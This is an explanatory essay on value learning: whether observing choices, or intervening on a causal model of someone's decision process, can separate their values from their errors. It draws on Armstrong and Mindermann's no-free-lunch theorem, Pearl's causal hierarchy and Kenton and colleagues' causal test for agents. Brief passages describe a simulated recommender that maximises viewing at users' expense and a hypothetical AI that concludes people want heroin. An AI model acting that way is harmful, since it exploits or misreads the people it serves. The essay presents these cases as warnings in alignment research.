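# Whether interventions on a decision process can identify a person's values

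## Separating values from rationality, and what a causal model adds

People usually infer what someone values from what that person chooses. Paul Samuelson developed this idea into an economic theory, revealed preference, in the 1940s. Around 2000, computer scientists took up the same task in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers which goals would make those actions sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning work with its counterpart in econometrics and finds that both assume people choose so as to maximise the reward they expect. Without that assumption, a choice is evidence about two unknowns, what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

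Suppose Nora buys lunch at a canteen, and picks fruit for dessert when she has time and cake when she is rushed. Perhaps she prefers fruit and hurry makes her careless. Perhaps she prefers cake, but talks herself out of it when she has time to worry about how it looks. Or perhaps neither choice is a mistake, and she wants comfort on a bad day and vitamins on a good one. Even a video of every lunch would be consistent with all three explanations.

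With a causal model of Nora's brain, we could work out what she would have chosen on the same day with ten more minutes, different information or a better mood, which no film shows. Whether these answers can separate her values from her mistakes depends on two bodies of theory, one about why choices alone don't determine a person's values and one about what we can work out from a causal model.

### Planners and rewards

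*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018) gives the standard formal statement of the difficulty. It describes a person by a *policy*, the full map from situations to the choices the person would make in them, including situations that never come up. The policy comes from a *reward function* and a *planner*, neither of which can be seen. The reward function represents the person's values by assigning a number to each choice in each situation. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, error and bias. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* form a *decomposition* of the policy π when *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that the planner, given those values, produces exactly that behaviour.

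To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can predict every dessert Nora would ever choose, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her. What can the observer conclude about *R*?

A policy alone does not rule out any reward function. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner maps *R* to π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R*. For example, suppose Nora's only goal were to collect teaspoons. A planner that outputs "cake when rushed, fruit otherwise" for every goal would still produce her behavior, so her behavior cannot rule that goal out.

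Other ambiguities in this field are less serious. Doubling all of Nora's rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how she ranks her options, so an observer doesn't need to tell these reward functions apart. Watching a perfectly rational agent in a single environment also leaves ambiguities, but an observer can resolve them by watching the agent in enough other environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity created by an unknown planner, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. This ambiguity can also make an assistant perform poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does for someone whose reward function it can't identify, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

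Some decompositions fit any possible policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. One pairs an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. Nora then wants nothing and reaches for the cake by reflex. Another pairs a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Nora does and 0 for everything else. She then wants cake when rushed and fruit when not, and never makes a mistake. A third flips the sign of both the greedy planner and its reward function, so Nora loathes every dessert she picks, and picks it because her planner selects the action with the lowest reward.

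Econometricians know another version of the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always define an option's reward as the logarithm of the probability that a person picks it. This estimate fits the observed behaviour perfectly but still differs from the true reward.

The sign flip also works on sensible decompositions. If the negative of a planner is defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. However carefully an observer builds a believable account of Nora, an account that reverses both her values and the way she acts on them fits her behaviour just as well.

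A preference for simple explanations does not rule out these pairs, however contrived they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by that measure the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Any decomposition already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function yields it, and a degenerate pair is little more than the policy plus a few lines of code. A believable decomposition has to include extra information, such as how much hurry impairs Nora's judgement, and its negated version is only a couple of minus signs longer.

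The results about the degenerate pairs and the negated twin are proved, but only for programming languages in which operations like negation are short. One could rig a language so that any favoured pair was the shortest. The claim that believable decompositions are longer than degenerate ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. Even if the conjecture is false, the negated twin remains, and it is the more alarming case because an assistant that acted on it would always work against Nora.

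Yet people constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, such as that hurry tends to make choices worse. Such an assumption about what counts as a value or an error is called a *normative assumption*.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

An investigator could also study the process that produces a person's choices. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann note that two algorithms with opposite aims can make the same move, and that someone who reads the code may be able to tell them apart. The nearest thing to code for a brain would be a *structural causal model*. It has a set of variables, a function for each variable that determines its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those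 background factors. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the functions for the other variables unchanged.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*). Answering questions at each higher level requires information that the level below lacks.

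Questions about seeing can be answered from records. For example, you could use till receipts and a calendar to work out the share of Nora's rushed lunches at which she took cake. But you couldn't tell from them whether hurry had anything to do with it, because a bad night's sleep might both make her late for lunch and leave her craving sugar.

Doing concerns what Nora would pick if somebody made her rush. Seeing and doing can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of a drug in which 74% of patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. If a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would, so the drug does harm on average. Patients who take it survive more often because doctors prescribe it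 mostly to those with a particular symptom. In this model, only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom, and the drug helps them.

A randomised experiment reaches the level of doing because it replaces the treatment's natural causes with a chance process unrelated to everything else. If a coin flip each morning determines whether a colleague schedules a meeting to start ten minutes after Nora sits down to lunch, bad sleep no longer affects whether she is rushed. Over enough lunches, any difference between the rushed and unhurried ones therefore comes from the hurry.

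Imagining is harder because it involves a *counterfactual*, which here means what a particular person would have done on a particular occasion had circumstances been different. Last Tuesday Nora was rushed and took cake, and the counterfactual is whether she would have taken fruit that same day if she had had time. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity for a population as the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among those who actually received another. No experiment measures such counterfactuals directly. Nobody can rerun Tuesday's lunch, and Wednesday's is a different occasion with a different appetite. Pearl makes the same point about drug trials: nobody can go back to the treated patients and see how they would have fared untreated.

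Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example of why even many experiments need not settle the matter indirectly. Their example concerns a patient who took a treatment and died, but the same arithmetic applies to dessert. Suppose half of Nora's days are craving days and half are ordinary, nobody can tell which is which, and she lives in one of two possible worlds.

| | Craving day | Ordinary day |
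|---|---|---|
| World A, rushed | cake | fruit |
| World A, unhurried | cake | fruit |
| World B, rushed | cake | fruit |
| World B, unhurried | fruit | cake |

However long it ran, the coin-flip experiment would find in both worlds that Nora took cake at half of the rushed lunches and half of the unhurried ones. The researcher would report that hurry makes no difference on average. In World A, hurry makes no difference on any single day either, because Nora would have chosen the same dessert without it. In World B, hurry reverses her choice every time. If her unhurried choices show what she really wants, then every rushed choice is a mistake in World B and none is in World A, even though the experimental evidence is identical.

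This is the usual situation. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a *causal hierarchy theorem*: if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its answers at a lower level fix all its answers at a higher level is zero. Exceptions exist, such as a model in which one variable copies another. Causal inference is still possible when assumptions are added to the data, and most of the field consists of finding out which assumptions suffice for which question.

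With the full model, we can calculate what the person would have chosen on Tuesday without the hurry. We work out which background factors fit what happened, hold them fixed, set hurry to "none" and run the functions again. In World B, the person chose cake in a hurry, so Tuesday must have been a craving day, and on a craving day without hurry they would have chosen fruit. A laboratory experiment cannot make this comparison, because it cannot repeat the same occasion with the same person.

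We are unlikely to have such a model of Nora soon. Bareinboim and colleagues call recovering a fully specified model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. Some philosophical proposals assume one, as June Ku's MetaEthical.AI does in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The assumption is still useful as a limiting case, because a few brain scans and a questionnaire can't settle any question about Nora's values that a complete model leaves open.

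There is reason to suspect that a causal model of Nora's decision process would still leave her values ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would choose in every situation. If a "situation" includes her mood and knowledge as well as the desserts on offer, then much of what the model adds is more information about what she would choose, and their theorem that choices alone can't separate values from rationality extends to it.

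### What it takes to identify a value

In statistics and economics, data and assumptions together *identify* a quantity when they leave only one possible value for it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) defines the identification region as the set of values coherent with the data and the assumptions. When that region is smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point, the quantity is *partially identified*, in the terms of *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Partial identification can still be useful, since someone who knew only that Nora does not hate fruit could cater for her.

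*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends first finding the region consistent with the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one shrinks it. This approach suits the problem of identifying values well. If we know Nora's entire policy but assume nothing about her planner, the region contains every reward function, so her values are not even partially identified.

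Assuming that she is rational and looks ahead shrinks the region, but not to a point. Rawat and Rust explain that one can assign an arbitrary bonus to each state of the world, add to the reward for each act the discounted bonus of the state it is expected to lead to, and subtract the bonus of the current state. This changes the rewards without changing her choices. The original and altered rewards do lead to different choices if the environment starts to respond differently to her acts. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments fix the reward function up to a constant. Varying the environment can evidently narrow down the possible rewards a great deal if the observer already knows how the person plans.

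Pooling evidence across conditions also requires assuming that the evidence from each condition bears on the same quantity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) has a medical example in which three clinicians' records each confine a probability of survival to an interval, and the intervals overlap only between 0.5 and 0.6. The overlap is a better answer than any one of the intervals, but only if all three bear on the same probability. If one clinician's patients are hardier than another's, the intervals are for different probabilities.

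The matching requirement for values is the *invariance assumption* that the person's values stay the same when a given condition changes. Formally, *R* does not depend on the part of the situation that records the condition. For Nora, this would mean that she values cake and fruit the same way whether she is in a rush or at leisure. Since she picks differently on the two kinds of day, her planner must have failed on at least one of them, unless she is indifferent between cake and fruit, but the assumption does not determine which. This inference also requires cake at leisure to be the same option as cake in a rush. If cake is quicker to eat, constant values and perfect rationality can explain both choices.

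Armstrong and Mindermann work through a more drastic case, in which an outside agent can either leave a person alone or use drugs or brain surgery to make her serve another goal. They consider two planners, one always rational and one rational only while she is left alone, and two reward functions, her original one and one that switches to the new goal at the takeover. Of the four combinations, observation excludes only the rational planner with the original reward function, because she would then have gone on behaving as before. The remaining three include the reading that the surgery gave her new values, which she now pursues rationally. The invariance assumption excludes every reading except the one in which she kept her values but stopped pursuing them rationally. The assumption is convincing here because most people already regard such surgery as an assault, but fewer would accept it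 if the intervention were a year of therapy.

Causal models come with a similar-sounding premise. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that intervening on one variable leaves the functions for all the others unchanged. This doesn't imply that a person's values stay the same. If hurry raises stress, and stress alters what Nora cares about, then hurrying her changes her values without changing any of those functions. Economists who work with partial identification speak of a Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but are harder to believe. Assuming that Nora's values are invariant involves this tradeoff separately for each condition, whether a different lunch hour, a new piece of information, or a darker mood.

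Such a model leaves two questions open. Does knowing what Nora would have chosen under other conditions narrow down which values she could have, and if so, by how much? And if we call certain conditions ideal, such as being well informed, unhurried and calm, and judge her values by her choices under them, have we discovered what she values or assumed it?

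## Why observing more conditions does not by itself narrow the values

Knowing what Nora would have chosen in another mood or with more time would not by itself narrow down what she wants. It would let us predict her choices much better and, if we already knew what she wanted, describe her mistakes in detail. This limit is easiest to see for conditions outside her head, because the no-free-lunch theorem already covers them.

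### Outside situations are already in the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an experimenter who can change what Nora knows. The policy in the theorem covers every state she could be in, and a state can include the whole history that led up to it. A lunch at which somebody has just told Nora that the cake contains hazelnuts is one state, and the same lunch without the remark is another. The policy also covers states in which somebody has manipulated or coerced her. Since the observer already has the whole policy, the observer would learn nothing new from an experiment that changes her information.

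Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed this as a challenge in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to work out from the table any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. It is easy only compared with the real task, in which an observer sees a tiny part of the table. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

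*What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, makes the same generous assumption more concrete. The observer may place a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of the life that led up to it, and observe their choices. One reader doubted the invariance assumption, objecting that people with different life experiences would end up with different values, so choices from these simulated lives would not describe a single set of values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today and adding the fake memories to the real ones, but agreed that even then a person's considered goals might depend on which arguments they happened to hear. The rest of this section assumes that values stay fixed, because the table would not be enough even then.

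Christiano explains that a perfect prediction of Nora only allows an assistant to imitate her. If she takes cake whenever she is rushed, the assistant will fetch her cake whenever she is rushed. To serve her better than she serves herself, it has to know which entries in the table are mistakes, and it can't learn that from a more accurate table. This is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". Simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are nearly rational, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city.

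An error model can be hard to spot. In the discussion of Shah's essay, a reader proposed first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning the values only from lives that go that way. Shah pointed out that this assumes people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go, which is itself an error model. The reader agreed that the exception was doubtful, admitting to being "almost certainly" mistaken on that subject too.

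More data can't help to choose between two sets of values that predict the same behaviour. As Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, every observation supports both equally, so their relative probability never changes. Armstrong compares this to a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. A physicist can ignore the angels because both theories give the same predictions, but the choice between two sets of values matters for an assistant, because acting on one could lead to a very different world from acting on the other.

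### Conditions inside the head

An intervention might also set Nora's mood, her tiredness or the activity of some part of her brain. Her policy π(*s*, *c*) is the choice she makes in outside situation *s* under such a condition *c*. We assume that her values, represented by the reward function *R*, do not depend on *c*, because this makes them easier to identify from interventions. The planner may depend on *c*, since otherwise a bad mood could never cause a mistake.

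The theorem still holds. For every policy π(*s*, *c*) and every reward function *R* that ignores *c*, some planner maps *R* to π. The same proof works because a planner that ignores its reward function can return π(*s*, *c*) just as it can return π(*s*). In the brain-surgery case, the invariance assumption left a single reading only because Armstrong and Mindermann considered just two planners and two reward functions. If every planner is allowed, assuming that the values stay fixed rules out no reward function.

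Interventions do rule out some planners. If a planner does not depend on *c* and the reward function is fixed, the planner must produce the same choice in every condition, so we can discard it once Nora's choice varies with her mood. This rules out the greedy pair, which could fit her choices only if its rewards changed with her mood, and its sign-flipped version. It also rules out the theory that Nora is always rational, with the same provisos as in the case of hurry.

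Observing more conditions rules out neither the indifferent pair nor the negated twin of any pair that responds to *c* and fits Nora's behaviour. If *p*(*R*) = π across all conditions, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = π across all conditions too, and −*R* is just as constant as *R*. For example, suppose Nora wants fruit but chooses cake when she is in a bad mood. Her choices fit equally well with her wanting cake and managing to choose it only when she is miserable.

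Counterfactuals don't break this symmetry either. In a structural causal model, we can write Nora's choice as a function *f*(*R*, *s*, *c*, *u*), where *R* is her values, *s* is the situation, *c* is the condition and *u* stands for background factors such as that day's appetite. In a second model, her values are −*R* and the function is *g*, defined by *g*(*R*, *s*, *c*, *u*) = *f*(−*R*, *s*, *c*, *u*). The two models give the same choice for every combination of *s*, *c* and *u*. They therefore predict the same till receipts, the same results for every experiment on her mood, and the same meal last Tuesday if she had had ten more minutes.

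In another essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine so simple that we can know everything about it. The machine can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. The machine starts by pressing B(0) and switches buttons each time the outsider presses X. Armstrong still finds three natural candidates for its reward. Perhaps its goal is to press B(0), and X interferes. Perhaps its goal is to press B(1), and X corrects a fault. Or perhaps X changes the goal itself. The invariance assumption rules out the third possibility but leaves the first two, even though we know exactly how the machine responds to every possible intervention on X.

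With people, we rarely notice the ambiguity because we resolve it without thinking. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* first imagines an AI that sensibly concludes that a daily coffee drinker would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. The same reasoning can lead to a much worse conclusion. After trying heroin, a person would behave as though they wanted more, so an AI might infer that people want heroin and that not taking it is their mistake. An AI could use a causal model to predict how someone would behave after a first dose. Most of us would blame the drug for that behaviour, but we can't infer this from the choices alone, because they would look the same if the drug had revealed what the person wanted all along.

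### Counting the pairs that remain

A made-up example shows that interventions can reveal a lot, but little of it about values. Nora has two options, cake and fruit, and strictly prefers the same one in every condition. In each of *n* conditions, her planner picks either the option she prefers or the other one. That makes 2 possible values and 2ⁿ possible planners, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ pairs.

Suppose we intervene to set each condition in turn and record what she takes. If she values fruit, her planner must have worked wherever she took fruit and failed wherever she took cake, so exactly one planner fits. If she values cake, only the opposite planner fits. With three conditions, the results might look like this.

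| Condition | Her choice | If she values fruit | If she values cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | cake | error | correct |
| Unhurried, alone | fruit | correct | error |
| Unhurried, in company | fruit | correct | error |

We started with 16 pairs and have 2 left, one for each value. With 20 conditions, we would start with over two million pairs and again have 2 left, because each extra condition doubles the number of possible pairs and observing her choice in it halves the number again. The data therefore rule out most of the pairs but leave both values possible, however many conditions we observe.

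The narrowing is useful to someone who knows the values from another source. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers recovered servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. The researchers could do this because they could reasonably treat the servers' reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Similarly, if Nora told us truthfully that she prefers fruit, we could conclude from the table that hurry is her only problem.

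Without such a source, we could assume that a person errs in only a minority of conditions. In the table, this implies that Nora values fruit, since valuing fruit would mean one error and valuing cake would mean two. But the result depends on how we divide up the conditions. Suppose we replace "rushed" with "rushed by a meeting", "rushed by a long queue" and "rushed by a late train", and find that Nora takes cake in all three. She now takes cake in three conditions and fruit in two, so the same assumption implies that she values cake, even though she behaves as before and we have only described the conditions more finely.

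We could repair the rule by giving each condition a weight and dividing the weight whenever we divide the condition. Splitting "rushed" into three would then change nothing. But Nora's choices don't determine how much each condition should count, so someone has to pick the weights. If we weight each condition by how often it occurs, a new job with shorter lunch breaks could reverse our verdict on Nora's values even if she would still make the same choice in every condition. Conditions that never occur would get no weight, although the main reason to use a causal model was to learn about them.

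### The information that is missing

Armstrong and co-authors also describe the gap in terms of information. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, treat the reward function, planner and policy as uncertain quantities and compare their entropies. Entropy, written *H*, measures how much we would learn by finding out what a quantity is. They state that

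*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π),

meaning that the pair of reward function and planner carries more information than the policy. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that normative assumptions have to make up the difference. One of their examples is that if somebody is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry and this is not a good thing. People rarely think to state such assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong expect that writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

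In the dessert example, if all 2ⁿ⁺¹ pairs are equally likely at the start, the pair carries *n* + 1 bits of information and the policy carries *n*. The difference is one bit however many conditions we observe, and that bit is whether Nora prefers cake or fruit.

The inequality is weaker than the theorem, though. It implies that the policy lacks some information, but not that this information concerns values. The missing information might all be about the planner, such as how Nora would behave if she wanted different things. The inequality also doesn't prove the conjecture that believable pairs need longer programs than degenerate ones. A pair can determine the answers to more questions than the policy does and still be the shortest way to generate that policy.

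Armstrong and Mindermann think the gap is large for real people because a believable pair has to specify how far each choice falls short of the best one. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for something. The pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy would include the price Nora would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, but not which of those prices reflects what the chocolate is worth to her.

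Asking people which of their choices are mistakes doesn't reliably supply the missing information either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values, and other work in which some subjects changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. They infer that a decomposition of a person's behaviour would also contain information about the person who made the decomposition, including their culture, their personality and how the issue was presented to them.

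A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong shows why the missing information matters. Each day, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe the user's weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end depends on how closely the video matches all ten. When a system has all ten numbers and maximises viewing, users finish about 77% of its videos, but their average score is −2.4, which is worse than the 0 they would get from doing something else. When a system picks the video users would most enjoy, they finish only about 46% but score about +3.

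The two sets of five numbers enter the viewing formula in the same way, so swapping the labels "preference" and "irrationality" would not change the predicted viewing. An observer could therefore learn all ten numbers from viewing records without learning which five are the preferences to serve. Gorman and Armstrong avoid this problem by supplying the labels themselves.

### Whether realistic planners solve the problem

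An obvious reply is that real planners are nothing like the ones in the theorem. No plausible account of Nora includes a rule that makes her take cake regardless of what she wants, and people don't reliably choose what they like least. Psychologists know something about how hurry and tiredness affect decisions, so we could consider only planners that fit this knowledge.

This would remove many absurd pairs, and some of the restrictions could be purely factual. For example, we might confirm with a causal model that hurry makes Nora compare fewer options. But she could compare fewer options whether she was looking for the best dessert or the worst. If the planners we allow include the negative of each planner, every reward function that fits her behaviour has an opposite that also fits.

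A restriction of this sort can still narrow the values. For instance, we could add yoghurt to the menu and assume that Nora picks either her favourite or her least favourite dessert in each condition. If she takes cake in some conditions and fruit in all the others, yoghurt must rank in the middle. That leaves two of the six possible rankings, each the reverse of the other. To choose between them, we have to treat a planner differently from its negative, for instance by assuming that people pursue what they value more often than they avoid it. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it is a normative assumption. It determines which of Nora's choices count as errors, and none of her choices could have disproved it.

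Biology doesn't easily solve this problem. Christiano suspects that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we were asking about. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar objection to the idea that many biases are efficient shortcuts for our ancestors' environments. That idea could help describe realistic planners, but it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. On that assumption, Nora's choice of cake might be a sensible way to get calories, and her choice of fruit might be a mistake.

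*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much assuming near-rationality contributes. The researchers simulated agents moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A program had to learn both how the agents planned and what their rewards were from 8,000 observed policies. The researchers assumed that an agent plans similarly in similar environments, but recognised that this still leaves the sign flip. They therefore also assumed that agents are close to optimal, and built this in by first training the program's planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent.

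With this head start, the program inferred rewards that would let a rational planner earn, on average, 86% of the best achievable true reward. Without it, the figure was about 3%. But when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the program without the head start correctly predicted 72% of a rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the program with it. Judging the programs only by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that had learned almost nothing about the rewards.

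Shah and colleagues also told the program the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 policies and asked it to infer the rest, and it achieved about 90%. This method assumes that somebody already knows what people want in most cases, instead of assuming that people are nearly rational. Both assumptions were easy to satisfy in the simulation because the researchers had chosen the agents' rewards and given most of the agents fairly mild biases.

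How much we can learn also depends on what we assume about a person's rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If we assume only that this person's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time, we can learn their preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others. If we assume instead that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of their choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, we can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function. The bound depends on how often they visit each state. But people like Nora aren't perfectly Boltzmann-rational, because that would require knowing the exact value of every action.

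## Whether intervening on internal parts shows which part is the goal

So far, we have changed the conditions of Nora's decisions and looked at what she chose. With a causal model of her brain, we could also change one part of the process and see how the other parts respond. Such experiments can reveal a lot about how the process works, but we can use them to tell which part, if any, represents her goal only if we already have a rule for what counts as a goal.

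### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, we can put the agent in any situation and record what it does, which gives us its policy. With *white-box* access, we can follow the algorithm that produces the behaviour, but its parts have no meaningful names, as if someone had replaced every name in a computer program with a random string. With *structured white-box* access, we also know which part contains the agent's beliefs, which contains its preferences and which selects its actions.

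Many algorithms produce the same policy, so knowing a person's complete policy doesn't tell us which algorithm they use. Even if we knew the algorithm completely, that wouldn't tell us which part is the goal, because many sets of labels for its parts would fit.

Interventions help us identify the algorithm that produces a person's behaviour. Suppose two programs both reproduce Nora's choices. One gives each dessert a score and picks the highest, and the other looks up the answer in a table. If Nora's brain works like the first program and we could lower its score for cake, she should switch to fruit. If it works like the table, we would find no score to lower. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple explanations also works well for identifying the algorithm, although it fails when we try to label which part is the goal.

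To see why the labels are harder, suppose we find that the score for cake is the product of two numbers, 0.5 and 0.8. One might be Nora's estimate of the chance that the cake is fresh, and the other how much she likes fresh cake. Halving either number halves the score, so this experiment can't show which one is the belief. We might then find that the first number falls when somebody tells her the cake is two days old, while the second stays the same. That would settle the question if we assumed that news about the cake changes her beliefs but not her preferences. Armstrong calls this a *structural assumption*, a broader category that includes normative assumptions.

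Without structural assumptions, we can even choose the boundaries of the parts. We could label nearly all of Nora's brain "action selector" and reduce her preferences to a wire that passes information along, which gives us the indifferent planner again. Or we could label nearly all of it "preferences" and get the greedy planner. It's also possible that no part of her brain stores her preferences. An onlooker might still be able to work them out from many parts together, just as an engineer could work out a car's top speed from its components although none of them stores it.

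### A causal test for goals

Perhaps we can recognise a goal by how behaviour adapts to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

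Their simplest example is an imaginary mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. We can change how icy the floor is or where the cheese usually is, and we keep each change for many rounds so the mouse can learn about it.

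| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese chooses right in the first case and left in the other two. In the last case, it chooses left because it will probably slip to the right.

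The mouse adapts both to the ice, which affects where it ends up, and to the cheese. To find out whether it cares about its position or the cheese for its own sake, suppose we cut the link between them, so that cheese turns up in half of the rounds wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. We can't show in the same way that it wants cheese only as a means to something else, because nothing in the model depends on the cheese.

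We also need to check that the mouse adapts its choices because of their effects. Suppose the mouse now slides left or right at random, whatever it chooses. If it stops adapting its choices to the location of the cheese, then its earlier choices depended on the effects they could have. In that case, the choice counts as a decision and the cheese as a *utility variable*, meaning something the mouse cares about for its own sake.

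Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before and fail the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. If we similarly included evolution in Nora's design process, we might again conclude that her goal is reproductive success.

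### What the causal test assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the utility variables and which agent each belongs to, under five assumptions. The most important is that every agent maximises its expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes. Agents must also break ties consistently, and only decisions may adapt to utility variables in the way the mouse's choice does. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Different agents must have separate goals that their own decisions can affect. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

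The assumption of rationality matters most for Nora. Suppose the canteen sells cake at one counter and fruit at the other, and sometimes swaps them. Nora follows the cake when she is rushed and the fruit when she isn't. She adapts to the swap either way, so we learn that she cares which dessert she gets. But we can't tell from the test whether hurry changes her values or leads her into a mistake. If it's a mistake, she doesn't always maximise her expected utility, and the theorem no longer applies.

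The diagram also doesn't show whether an agent wants more or less of a utility variable. A mouse trying to avoid cheese would adapt to the same changes as one trying to get it and would produce the same diagram, so the sign flip is a problem here too.

The experiments on the mouse record only how it behaves in altered surroundings, not what happens inside it, so an observer who knew its full policy would already know the results. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to them, and a mouse that wants nothing and moves by reflex could pass every test. Kenton and colleagues rule out this explanation by defining a goal as something that an agent's behaviour adapts to. This definition is sensible for many purposes, including checking whether a machine is trying to influence something. But it doesn't allow for the possibility that some of the things Nora pursues are mistakes, which is what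 we wanted to find out.

The results also depend on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues illustrate with a thermometer. Someone draws up a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. If we include all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If we leave out the readings, the goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. Similarly, we might conclude that Nora values fruit for its own sake, then add her health to the model and find that she wants fruit only for the vitamins.

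The goal that the test finds also depends on how finely we divide the system. Kenton and colleagues apply the test inside a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. When they model the parts separately, they find two agents. The actor's goal is to get a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately. They can also accurately describe the whole system as one agent whose goal is reward. If Nora's brain has parts like these, we would have to decide which part's goal, or the whole system's, counts as hers before we could use the test to find it.

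### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what happens when it is missing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

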